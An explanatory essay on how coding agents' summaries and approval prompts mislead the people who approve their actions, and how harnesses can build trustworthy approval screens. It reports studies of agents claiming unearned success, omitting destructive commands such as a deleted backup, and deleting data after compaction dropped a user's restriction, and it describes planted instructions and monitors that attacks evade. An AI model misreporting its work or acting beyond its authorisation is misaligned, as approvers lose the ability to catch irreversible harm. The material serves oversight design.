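Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, did one of these things in five of its 18 runs, and Claude Code did in two. Most combinations never did. The count pools all three faults, so Gemini CLI could have left from zero to five destructive commands unmentioned. The difference between products is still a reason to test the one in use.

### The defence of brevity

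A summary should be short, because one that covered all 59 actions would be as long as the log, and the approver would soon stop reading it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept this themselves. If an agent reads fifty files, leaving them out of its report helps the reader.

The migration example strengthens this defence, because its summary would score very well on both measures even though relying on it would have lost the shop its open orders. The summary's claims match four of the seven calls that ran, so its omission is 0.43, less than half the average. If a reader inferred four commands from it, recoverability would be 2 · 4 / (4 + 7), or about 0.73, compared with an average of 0.20.

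So a summary should be judged by whether the facts it omits would change the decision, not by the share of actions it mentions. It can omit the failed copy in call 2, since call 4 replaced that copy and knowing about it wouldn't change the decision. But it has to mention the deleted backup, because without a backup the deletion of the old table is final. If each order is worth €80, the approver is risking about €249,000 in open orders to free some disk space.

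The need for brevity also doesn't explain why the summary left out the deleted backup. "I later deleted the backup" is five words, about as many as the summary used to give the number of tests. A better excuse is that the agent can't always know which fact matters, because that depends on what the approver already knows and on what else could go wrong. That excuse has some merit, but it's also a reason not to rely on the agent to choose the facts.

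### Drift towards the stated plan

When an agent departs from its plan, the report may describe something closer to the plan than to what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested this by reducing the plan (P), the log (L) and the report (R) to sequences of action types. They then used the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, allowing gaps. With |P| and |R| as the number of steps in the plan and the report, their two measures are:

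divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Divergence is 0 if the log contains every planned step in order, and 1 if it contains none. Repair is positive if the report resembles the plan more than the log. It is called repair because the report mends the gap between the plan and the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits one and never runs the tests, but its report mentions all three steps. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. The report contains all three planned steps, but only two of them happened, so repair is also 1 − 2/3.

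In the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, median repair was exactly zero and repair was positive in 38.7 percent, so reports didn't generally drift towards the plan. But repair rose with divergence, by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1 between a plan fully carried out and one fully abandoned. This slope hardly changed when Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three sequences.

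Part of the rise comes from the formulas themselves. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan must also be in the log, and repair can't exceed zero. Each planned step missing from the log raises the maximum possible repair. Reports don't have to come near that maximum, so there may well be real drift in the data. Comparing the reports with randomly shuffled ones would show how much of the slope comes from the formulas, but the study doesn't do this.

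The frequency of drift also depends on how it is defined. An alternative formula, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reject because it penalises short reports, gave positive repair values in 73.1 percent of sessions. Six action types are also too coarse to catch the drift in the migration summary, because comparing two tables and counting the rows of one are both commands. Replacing one with the other leaves the sequence of action types unchanged. An approver who has seen the plan would be the most likely to misread "I then checked the row count", because she expects a comparison there.

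### Claims of success without support

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims in the reports had no support in the log. A model judged 35.3 percent of claims unsupported. To validate the measure, they judged 99 claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. Their verdicts matched the model's on only 55. Given how often each side chose "supported", chance alone would produce about 45 matches. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185.

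The model credited the agent with 37 claims that the human coding rejected, while the reverse happened only seven times. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore call 35.3 percent a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it. Even "lower bound" seems too strong, since the measure doesn't support any error rate. The sample of 99 included only claims that the fixed rules couldn't place and was balanced across the model's verdicts, and the human coding also overturned seven of the model's 33 "unsupported" verdicts.

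In one case, the agent reported that all tests passed, but the log contained only text searches through the test files. In another, it reported that it had pushed its changes to the remote copy of the project, but the log contained no push.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a better basis for a rate because people judged the reports. One researcher checked 435 reports from the same collection against the records, and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37 percent, and three or more in 57. Yang and colleagues caution against treating the sample's rate as the rate for the whole collection. The 37 percent is a share of reports, not claims, so its closeness to the 35.3 percent above is a coincidence.

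Of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69 percent overstated success. The agents had often done real work behind these claims. In one case, a database migration had to give the same indexes (lookup structures that speed up searches) to new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But for tables whose key already had the new form, the code stopped before the step that created the indexes.

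In another case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but for the previous version, so an approver who asked for evidence would have received a real result that didn't apply to the fix.

Test results are especially weak evidence when the agent wrote the tests. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build features over several stages, compares the agents' own tests with hidden ones. The agents' own tests were passing at the end of 73.8 percent of stages. Of those stages, 52.7 percent also passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4 percent among all stages. After a failed stage, only 24.5 percent of the stages that passed the agent's own tests also passed the hidden ones. A summary that truthfully reports that all tests pass may therefore give an approver almost no new information.

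How often failing agents claim success depends heavily on the setting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined thousands of runs on two benchmarks. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, agents claimed success in 45 to 48 percent of failed runs when only the agent could act on the system, but in only 3 percent in a telecom setting where the simulated customer could act too. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps by writing code, they claimed success in 75.8 percent of failed runs that included an explicit statement about the outcome. The telecom figure may be low because a customer who tries the repair notices when it hasn't worked.

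Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, the record didn't support nine reports, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure contradicted the record. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with agents having more to gain from overstating than from understating. An approver can usually accept "I couldn't finish this" at face value and should focus on checking claims of completion.

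However, Yang and colleagues' annotators would have counted the migration summary among the 273 reports in which they found no unfaithful claim. They looked for claims that the records contradicted or didn't support, and the records support every sentence in the summary. The 37 percent therefore excludes reports that mislead only through omissions or wording.

### Softened wording and short descriptions

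"A small share of rows with missing dates" is accurate, since 3,112 of 1,200,000 rows is about a quarter of one percent. But it is misleading because it describes the rows by a technical property instead of saying that they are the shop's undelivered orders. "All 3,112 undelivered orders" is shorter, and an approver who read it would probably stop the deletion.

Summaries can also state a claim more strongly than the agent that first made it. Yang and colleagues describe an audio problem in which one agent, working for another, suggested that a component might not be receiving any audio. The final report stated as fact that the component's output carried no audio data, although nothing in the records had isolated that component as the cause. An approver who reads such a report may allow a drastic repair based on a guess.

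Models wrote all the reports discussed so far after doing the work. At an approval gate, the approver usually sees a much shorter text, often one line that the model writes to describe a command before it runs. In 20 runs, Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, had Claude Code issue a command that touched a particular file, then checked automatically whether the description contained any part of the file's name. In two runs, or 10 percent, it didn't. With so few runs, the true rate for this setup could plausibly be from about 3 to 30 percent.

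Wang stresses that the check compares words and doesn't measure whether a person was misled. It would flag "Remove temporary build files" for leaving out the file names, even though that may be a fair description of the command. It would pass "Tidy up `orders` after the migration" because the description names the table, even though it doesn't say that the command deletes the table. The verb probably matters more than the name here. A builder who adapts this check should also test whether the description states the effect, such as deleting, sending or paying.

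### Restrictions lost when a context is condensed

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long task fills the context, the harness usually has a model summarize the work so far and continues from that summary. Engineers call this compaction. Here the agent itself reads the summary, and it loses any information the summary leaves out.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, show how compaction can remove an approval requirement. They asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest e-mails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted user told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted e-mails in 30 sessions.

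The instruction survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted e-mails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37 percent) and in two of the 25 where it survived (8 percent). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. That is a large improvement, but the agent can still disobey an instruction that is in its context.

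Stronger models also omit restrictions from their summaries. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long programming tasks. One benchmark's instructions included three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one of these rules was missing from the first summary, and about two were missing after the tenth compaction. In real sessions from SWE-chat, summaries omitted instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as instructions about what to build.

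Salle and colleagues argue that an agent can recover much of its progress by rereading its own files, while a restriction often exists only in the conversation. Forcing compaction earlier, and therefore more often, barely changed the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so a builder who checks only whether tasks succeed would not notice that a restriction had been lost.

The harm seems to come from what the summary leaves out rather than from its length. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compares a full context with two condensed versions in four areas chosen because violations were common there. Agents never exceeded their authority with the full context or with the condensed version that kept the restrictions. When the condensed version omitted the restrictions, agents exceeded their authority in 87 percent of cases.

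For an approver, a lost restriction is the hardest distortion to detect. The agent in the migration example no longer has the instruction about finance, so if the approver asked "Is there any reason not to delete the table?", it could honestly answer no. An approver who didn't write the original instruction doesn't know about it either, so the harness has to keep the user's restrictions where compaction can't remove them.

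### What persuades a reader

These omissions and changes matter mainly if approvers trust the agent's account. The ideal experiment would give people the same log with different summaries and count how many approve the action. None of the studies discussed here did this, but some show related effects.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen and colleagues, includes an experiment that rewarded models only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the training hadn't improved the explanations, and people who found them unconvincing tended to choose "unsure", so they withheld approval from correct work because it was poorly explained. When a person must approve an irreversible action, it is more dangerous to make the opposite error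 and approve wrong work because it is well explained.

Models that act as judges are also open to persuasion. Advani tested how well five models, with five different prompts, detected false claims of success. On tau2-bench, no combination scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The judges relied on signs such as confident closing language instead of checking whether the system had changed. Simple detectors based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on the same benchmark. This supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's own prose from its automatic reviewer, though that reviewer judges commands rather than finished work.

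In ordinary coding, a reader can often recover from a misleading report. Yang and colleagues found that sorting out a case took a median of three further user messages and under six minutes of recorded agent activity, though some took far longer. But these users noticed the problem while it could still be corrected, and the person approving the migration can do that only before the deletion.

### How training can reward a persuasive account

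Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters can reward only what they notice, so if they can't tell whether the work is correct, they will rate a convincing account of it just as highly when the work is wrong.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows the incentive. Suppose an agent fails at a task and can either admit it or claim success. Raters approve of an honest admission with probability a, and they notice a false claim and reject it with probability q. The false claim earns approval more often whenever:

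1 − q > a

If raters approve 30 percent of honest admissions and notice 40 percent of false claims, they approve the other 60 percent of false claims. Training then favours false claims until raters notice more than 70 percent of them. A developer can also reduce the incentive to make false claims by having raters reward honest admissions more.

Wen and colleagues tested this directly by comparing models trained on an ordinary, imperfect reward with the models described above, which were rewarded only for correct work. They concluded that the imperfect reward taught models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. Rewarding only correct work had fewer of these side effects. The 2024 tests used question answering and programming tasks, so they show that the mechanism can work but not how strongly it affects current agents.

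Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 16,118 episodes, drawn from 20,574 real sessions, in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had reported inaccurately on its own work in 22.6 percent of these episodes, and that share grew between February 2025 and April 2026. Tang and colleagues suggest that rewards may favour correct code and responses that sound complete, because honest reporting is harder to measure. But the overall rate of episodes per user message fell over the same period, so the growing share may only mean that agents improved faster at writing code than at reporting on it.

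Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent's tools will return, is a clearer example of the incentive. According to Yang and colleagues, it learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an automatic judge without making the predictions more accurate. They also cite a test in which fixed persuasive answers, with no information about the task, won less than 1 percent of comparisons before a model judge. Persuasive wording seems to need some real content to be effective, and an agent that has done half the job has plenty to put in its summary.

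Summaries can also mislead for reasons other than training. Compaction can remove a restriction even if training never rewarded the omission, and an agent that misreads a test result will report it wrongly by mistake. In Parikh's scenarios, most combinations of model and harness never took a shortcut and then reported the job as done. But his tasks were small, and with only three runs of each, he could have missed behaviour that appears only occasionally.

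A company that fine-tunes its agent on its approvers' answers can recreate the incentive to write misleading summaries, because the training rewards every approval, including approvals based on misleading summaries. If the company uses those answers at all, it should first check the approved actions against the log and remove cases where the agent did something other than what the approver agreed to.

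## Building the request that the approver sees

A component outside the agent's control must build the request from the action itself, because an approver can't spot a deleted backup if the agent's account never mentions it. This component is usually the harness, since it already has the exact tool call and can look up whatever else the approver needs, such as a row count or the name on a bank account. The agent may add a comment, but the request must make sense without it.

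### What you see is what you sign

This problem existed before AI agents, in electronic contract signing, where a person reads text on a screen but the software signs a file, and the two can differ. Engineers call the requirement that they match "what you see is what you sign". Hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to digital money, meet this requirement by showing the payment details on their own screen. A protected chip sends the details straight to that screen, so a virus on the computer can't change them on the way.

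Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, applies this requirement to agents under the name Consent Integrity, and notes that security researchers have shown approval dialogs to be forgeable. A system has Consent Integrity if it meets four conditions for every action with serious consequences:

1. A trusted component produces the description from the real action and takes nothing from the agent's account of it.
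2. The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go, whether the action reads passwords and whether it destroys something for good.
3. The request and the answer travel over a channel in which the agent can't write, cover anything up or answer for the user.
4. No other action can run under the approval.

When an agent asks "Shall I continue?" in its own chat window, the request fails the first condition (the description) and the third (the channel), because the agent writes the question and controls the window. If the harness asks in a separate window, the request meets the third condition, but it still fails the first if that window shows the agent's summary.

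European payment rules contain a similar requirement. According to *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), a payer who confirms a remote payment with a code must see the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the code.

A payment is easy to display because the approver already understands an amount and a name. An agent's action may be a line of shell code whose effect depends on a script in another file, so the trusted component must determine what the line does before describing it. No analysis can do this for every program. Weng therefore settles for a weaker version of the second condition, in which the component shows every fact it can reliably extract and marks the rest "uninspectable", so that it never presents an action as safe without having determined what it does.

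### How much the software can explain

Weng tested a prototype of this analysis on two public collections of commands. One lists 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, and the other gives 28,798 examples of normal use.

The prototype let 133 of the misuses (10.0 percent) pass without warning about them or marking them uninspectable. That figure probably overstates the danger, since most of these commands only wrote to temporary folders and eight did things as harmless as creating a folder. Weng attributes 21 to real gaps in the analysis. The prototype marked 87.0 percent of the ordinary commands uninspectable and let only 4.1 percent run without a prompt.

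Both results depend on the prototype's list of trusted programs. Every misuse that passed silently ran through a program on that list, so a shorter list would let fewer misuses pass, but even more ordinary commands would need a prompt. Better analysis helps somewhat. When Weng added a few missing checks, silent passes fell from 15.0 to 10.0 percent.

The "uninspectable" mark gives an approver very little information. It appeared on about 60 percent of the misuses and on nearly 90 percent of the ordinary commands. The comparison is rough because the collections cover different programs, but an approver who sees the mark on so many ordinary commands will soon ignore it. Only 405 of the 1,330 misuses, or 30 percent, came with a specific warning that the approver could act on.

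These figures apply to an agent with a command line. A tool that issues refunds takes an order number, an amount and an account, and the harness can show all of these without decoding anything. In the approval system that Kodathala and colleagues built, every tool declares its fields in advance and the system rejects any call with an unknown field. The shop's complaints agent could use only tools like this. It is harder to build a coding agent without a command line, but its builder can still move the most dangerous actions, such as deleting a database, into separate tools.

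### The agent's description against a card

Kodathala and colleagues call the request an approval card. The card lists every recipient, account, web address and file path that the action involves, and flags recipients the user has never dealt with. It keeps the agent's explanation collapsed under a label that marks it as untrusted.

In a test of what the card adds, 15 language models acted as approvers for 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30 percent of the harmful requests from the agent's description alone and 98 percent from the card. In one case, the description left out an e-mail recipient, and all 15 models approved the request but refused it when they saw the card.

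The models also refused 16 percent of the harmless requests when they saw the card, and none when they saw only the description. Of the 103 refusals, 88 objected to placeholder text that Kodathala and colleagues had put where the body of a message or file would be. Without those 88 refusals, the rate would have been about 2 percent. A real card can have the same problem if it shows, for example, an internal template code instead of the letter that the customer will receive.

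The result shows that the card nearly always contained the fact that should have stopped the action, while the description often didn't. The 98 percent isn't a detection rate for human approvers, because no people took part and, unlike a model, a tired person doesn't read every line of a card.

A card can also be too short. Kodathala and colleagues tried one that showed only the payee and the amount, as a bank might. In one test with a simulated approver and an honest agent's comment, 20 percent of attacks succeeded with the short card, compared with 6 percent with the full card. The short card left out details such as the text of an e-mail or an extra recipient.

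They also compared a card on the user's phone with the same card on the computer where the agent ran. The results were identical in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and simulated approver, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. This is expected, because none of the tests tampered with the computer's display. A builder with limited time should get the card right before adding a second device, which protects against a different problem, an agent or attacker that has taken over the computer.

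### A permitted file with forbidden rows

An accurate approval card can still lead to the wrong decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the external auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks to send that file to the auditor.

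The agent is allowed to use the e-mail tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. An approval request built from this tool call would show all of that correctly, and the approver would have no reason to refuse. The harm comes from combining this step with an earlier one. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. They distinguish it from a local failure, such as a payment to a forbidden account, which is visible in the call itself.

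To catch it, the harness has to keep track of where each file came from. A recorder notes every tool call with its actual arguments and effects. Whenever the agent writes a file, the new file inherits the origins of everything that went into it:

origins(new file) ⊇ origins(input 1) ∪ origins(input 2) ∪ … ∪ origins(input k)

The sign ⊇ means "contains at least". In the invoice case, the agent selects raw rows and writes them to `report.csv`, so the file's origins include those rows. If the agent then copied the file under another name, the copy would inherit the same origins. The rule is deliberately cautious and counts an input even if nothing from it ended up in the new file, because the recorder can't always detect whether anything did.

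Checking only the file's sources would cause false alarms here, because a legitimate file of totals also comes from the raw rows, even though the rows were added up rather than copied. Hossain and colleagues' monitor therefore compares the user's restriction with the recorded steps that produced the file, not just with its sources. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, when the record has gaps, "unknown".

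The approver's screen quotes the user's restriction word for word. Below that are the file's history and the exact transfer awaiting approval. Directly above the buttons, a sentence links the two: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The approver can open the recorded events behind that sentence. The screen doesn't label the transfer as a violation, so she still has to compare the sentence with the restriction.

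Quoting the restriction would also have helped with the shop's database migration, because the approver would have seen the manager's instruction about the finance team, which the agent had lost.

### Four screens for the same decision

Hossain and colleagues tested this screen against three others. Eighty volunteers each saw only one kind of screen and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

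| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and the exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's restriction and the full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

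Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Adding the arguments, the restriction and the log cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points. Rearranging those facts around the consequence cut them by a further 8.3 points, but with 20 people per screen this could be chance. After adjusting for differences between tasks and between people, the estimated reduction was 7.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. People were also about five seconds faster with the rearranged screen than with the log, and the interval for that difference only just excluded zero.

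A builder who lacks the resources to track the origins of files can therefore get much of the benefit by showing the exact call, the original instruction and the log. This may not hold for long tasks. The longest tasks in the study had 12 steps, while the median coding session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection had 59 actions. In the 12-step tasks, people approved 20 of 60 unsafe requests with the log and 13 of 60 with the rearranged screen, so the gap might well grow as logs get longer, but nobody has tested that.

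The screens with more information also led people to refuse more legitimate requests. This matters a lot when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and the rates in the table hold. The short description would stop nine of the 20 and wrongly refuse about 82 of the other 980. The best screen would stop 15 and wrongly refuse about 139. The shop would prevent six more harmful actions but wrongly refuse 57 more requests. That is worthwhile only if a harmful action does more than about nine times as much damage as a wrong refusal. A deleted database obviously does, but an €80 refund may not.

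The rates probably wouldn't be exactly the same outside the study, since people who expect half of all requests to be unsafe read them differently from people who see one unsafe request in fifty. The participants were also unpaid volunteers from social media with none of their own money or data at risk.

The rearranged screen didn't help people catch one kind of violation, where the problem depended on a chain of several steps. They approved seven of 30 such unsafe requests with the rearranged screen, the same as with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too short to convey such a chain and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

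### When the monitor gets it wrong

The participants always saw a correct sentence about the consequence. In a real system, the monitor has to find any consequences itself, and if it misses one, nothing on the screen shows the approver that it is missing.

Hossain and colleagues ran the monitor on 120 prepared violations. It detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It detected a larger share of local violations (38 of 40) than of cumulative ones (69 of 80). On 120 matching harmless cases, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. The cases are variants of only 24 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases would be.

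They then removed parts of the monitor to see which ones mattered for the 80 cumulative violations:

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations found, of 80 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 69 |
| Without the origins of files | 48 |
| Without the user's restriction | 30 |
| Without a memory of earlier steps | 16 |
| Complete, but with part of the event record missing | 51 |
| Complete, against attacks adapted to it | 60 |

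Without the user's restriction, false alarms also tripled, from 5 to 15 in 120. The general warnings about sensitive actions that many products show are evidently a poor substitute for the user's stated rule.

The row with the incomplete record is the main concern. The monitor works well if it sees every event, but a real company has tools that don't record what they read, and an agent can combine data inside a program it has written itself. Builders can find out in advance which of their tools leave gaps in the record.

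The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. This reduced the number of unsafe actions carried out from 52 to six in 120 runs with one agent and from 58 to seven with another. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Both agents ran on small open models, so the numbers may differ for stronger ones.

In these runs, the monitor blocked every "unknown" as well as every violation. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person instead, with a note of what information is missing. That seems the better use of an approver's time, because she may be able to find it, for instance by opening the file.

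They also warn that a confident but wrong sentence about the consequence could create the misplaced trust it is meant to prevent. The study never showed participants a wrong sentence, so we don't know how often people would catch one.

### Clearer displays and false confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence of such misplaced trust. It describes three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, the prototype with the action guard. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

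Participants in one study used the product's ordinary display, which lists every step with summaries in between. One task was to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, the displayed steps listed three items as added to a shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

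Another study compared three shorter displays of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy followed by the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the checklist. Each display was used with different tasks, so the ranking is only tentative.

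People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. This is a good reason not to build an approval request around the agent's steps, since sensible steps can still lead to a wrong payment. Several participants particularly liked the list of assumptions, and one ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent had failed to find.

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with links to the full list of steps. Each participant judged some answers with the ordinary display and some with the new one.

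| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display made people faster at finding errors but not meaningfully more accurate. More troubling, it removed a difference in confidence between people who had accepted a wrong answer and people who had accepted a right one. With the ordinary display, the first group was noticeably less sure, and that doubt might prompt an approver to look again. The groups are small, and the interval for the rise in confidence after wrong acceptances only just excludes zero.

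Green check marks may be part of the reason. The researchers placed them by hand according to the agent's own record of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a check mark. This made an unverified claim look like a test result. In Hossain and colleagues' study, where the facts came from recorded events, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the rearranged screen than with the log. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove that the source of the facts made the difference, but there is no harm in reserving check marks for what the software has verified itself.

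Professional programmers take similar shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports interviews with developers who use coding agents. Several treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it then did, and judged the work partly by how good the plan seemed.

### What place remains for the agent's own words

The harness can show that a refund goes to a new account, but usually not why. The customer may have written that she closed the old account, and perhaps only the agent has read her message. If the request left out the agent's explanation entirely, the approver would have to find that message or refuse a legitimate refund.

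Weng's design, like the card, keeps the explanation and labels it as untrusted. Whether a label is enough depends on the reader. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who believes the agent's text whenever it is visible. In one test, 54 percent of attacks succeeded against this approver with the card, the same share as with the agent's description alone. When the explanation was removed from the card, 5 percent succeeded. The result follows from how they programmed the approver, so it doesn't indicate how many real people ignore such labels. It does show that including the explanation can cancel the protection the rest of the card provides.

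It is probably safest to keep the agent's explanation hidden until the approver asks for it, so that she reads the facts first. It also helps to let the agent link to evidence. If the agent says "The customer closed her old account", for example, a link to the customer's message lets the approver check the claim.

Links can also give approvers false confidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. A link should therefore open the exact log entry with the relevant line visible, and the harness should at least confirm that the entry exists and belongs to this task.

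A second model could write the summary from the execution log without seeing the first agent's prose. It would be less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes about its own work, and it could explain a shell command in plain language to an approver who can't read one. But it can omit the decisive fact just as easily as the first agent, and the log may contain hostile text from a web page. None of the studies here tested whether people decide better with such a summary, so it should accompany the facts under a separate label, not replace them.

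The automatic reviewer in Claude Code sees only the user's messages and the bare tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's one-line descriptions of commands. It also removes the agent's prose, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed, and the results that tools return, because planted instructions usually arrive in them.

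Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. When the reviewer was also given the prose and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real cases in which agents had gone too far. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. It needed the user's own words to distinguish harmful actions from requested ones.

This has a drawback. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepted this at first but has since supplied some of the missing information with facts that the agent doesn't write. For example, when a command could discard unsaved changes to code, the reviewer now sees which changes exist. Anthropic reports that after such additions, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent on a set of artificial attacks by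 Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

OpenAI withholds neither the prose nor the tool results, and the two companies' published tests are too different to settle the matter. For human approvers, the answer may depend on who they are. A user who gave the instruction two minutes ago knows why the agent is acting, but a colleague in finance who first sees the task in the request needs some explanation of its purpose. The user's original message is a better source for that explanation than the agent.

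### Previews made by tools

Some tools already produce a good account of what an action will change. The best-known account of this kind is the diff, a line-by-line comparison of a file before and after an edit. Version-control software computes it from the files, so the agent has no influence on what it includes. Wang and colleagues found diffs in Claude Code's prompts for file edits and in Devin's review of finished code.

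Tools that manage servers and networks offer something similar. Terraform, for example, can print a plan of everything it would create, change or destroy before it acts. An approver who can't read the configuration files can still see from the plan that a change described as "renaming the database" would destroy one database and create another.

| Preview | What it shows well | What it doesn't show |
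|---|---|---|
| Code diff | Every line that the agent added or removed | What the program will do when it runs |
| Infrastructure plan | Which servers, databases and permissions will appear, change or vanish | What data they hold and who depends on them |
| List of affected files or records | How much a deletion or mass edit will touch | Which of the items matter |
| Payment or message card | The amount, recipients and full text | Whether the customer is entitled to the money |

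All of them describe the change accurately but don't explain its effects. For example, a diff may show that a single line was removed, but not that removing it switches off a login check. The builder can help by adding facts from other systems, such as the number of rows in the database that the plan would destroy. For code changes, Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a reviewer examines the test output, the results of automated code analysis and the project's own rules, as well as the diff.

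Length is the other weakness, because hardly anyone will read a complete diff of three thousand lines. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* complained that after each correction they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. The harness can save them much of this work by also showing what has changed since the version they last reviewed.

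The approval system should also keep a copy of what it showed the approver. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that a log may preserve the decision without the evidence the reviewer saw. If a deletion then turns out to be a mistake, nobody can tell whether the approver overlooked a warning or never got one.

### One deletion, two requests

In the shop's database migration, the agent wants to delete the old `orders` table. A typical request might look like this:

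> **The agent wants to run a database command.**
>
> "The migration is finished and all 212 tests pass. The last step is to clean up the old table."
>
> Yes / Yes, and don't ask again / No

The approver can't tell from this which table the agent will delete, how much data it holds or whether a copy exists. "Clean up" hides the deletion. The middle button is worse than it looks because it could also cover the next table.

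A better request for the same action takes every line from the tool call, the log or a fresh look at the database:

| On the screen | Where the harness gets it |
|---|---|
| Permanently delete the table `orders` in the live database (1,200,000 rows) | The waiting tool call and a new count |
| No backup exists. The agent deleted today's backup to free space | The backup store and call 3 in the log |
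| 3,112 rows are missing from the new table. All are undelivered orders | Call 4, and the shop's note that a blank delivery date means "not delivered" |
| Instruction from the manager: "Keep the old table until finance has confirmed the totals." No confirmation found | The manager's stored message and the finance team's records |
| The comparison of the two tables timed out, and nobody has repeated it | Call 5 and the rest of the log |
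| Comment from the agent, not checked (closed) | The agent |
| Buttons: "Keep the table" and "Delete 1,200,000 rows permanently" | Fixed text for this kind of action |

This takes perhaps half a minute to read. The approver learns that the deletion is final, that it would destroy open orders and that the manager has forbidden it for now. She doesn't need to understand databases to refuse. The sequence of the lines matters because an approver in a hurry may read only the top two. The screen leaves out the tests, which never touched the real orders.

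Each button's label names the result of choosing it rather than offering a general "Yes". If an answer grants anything beyond the action, the label has to include that too. Anthropic's *permission modes* explains that approving a plan in Claude Code also changes how the session handles later actions, so one of the buttons reads "Yes, and use auto mode".

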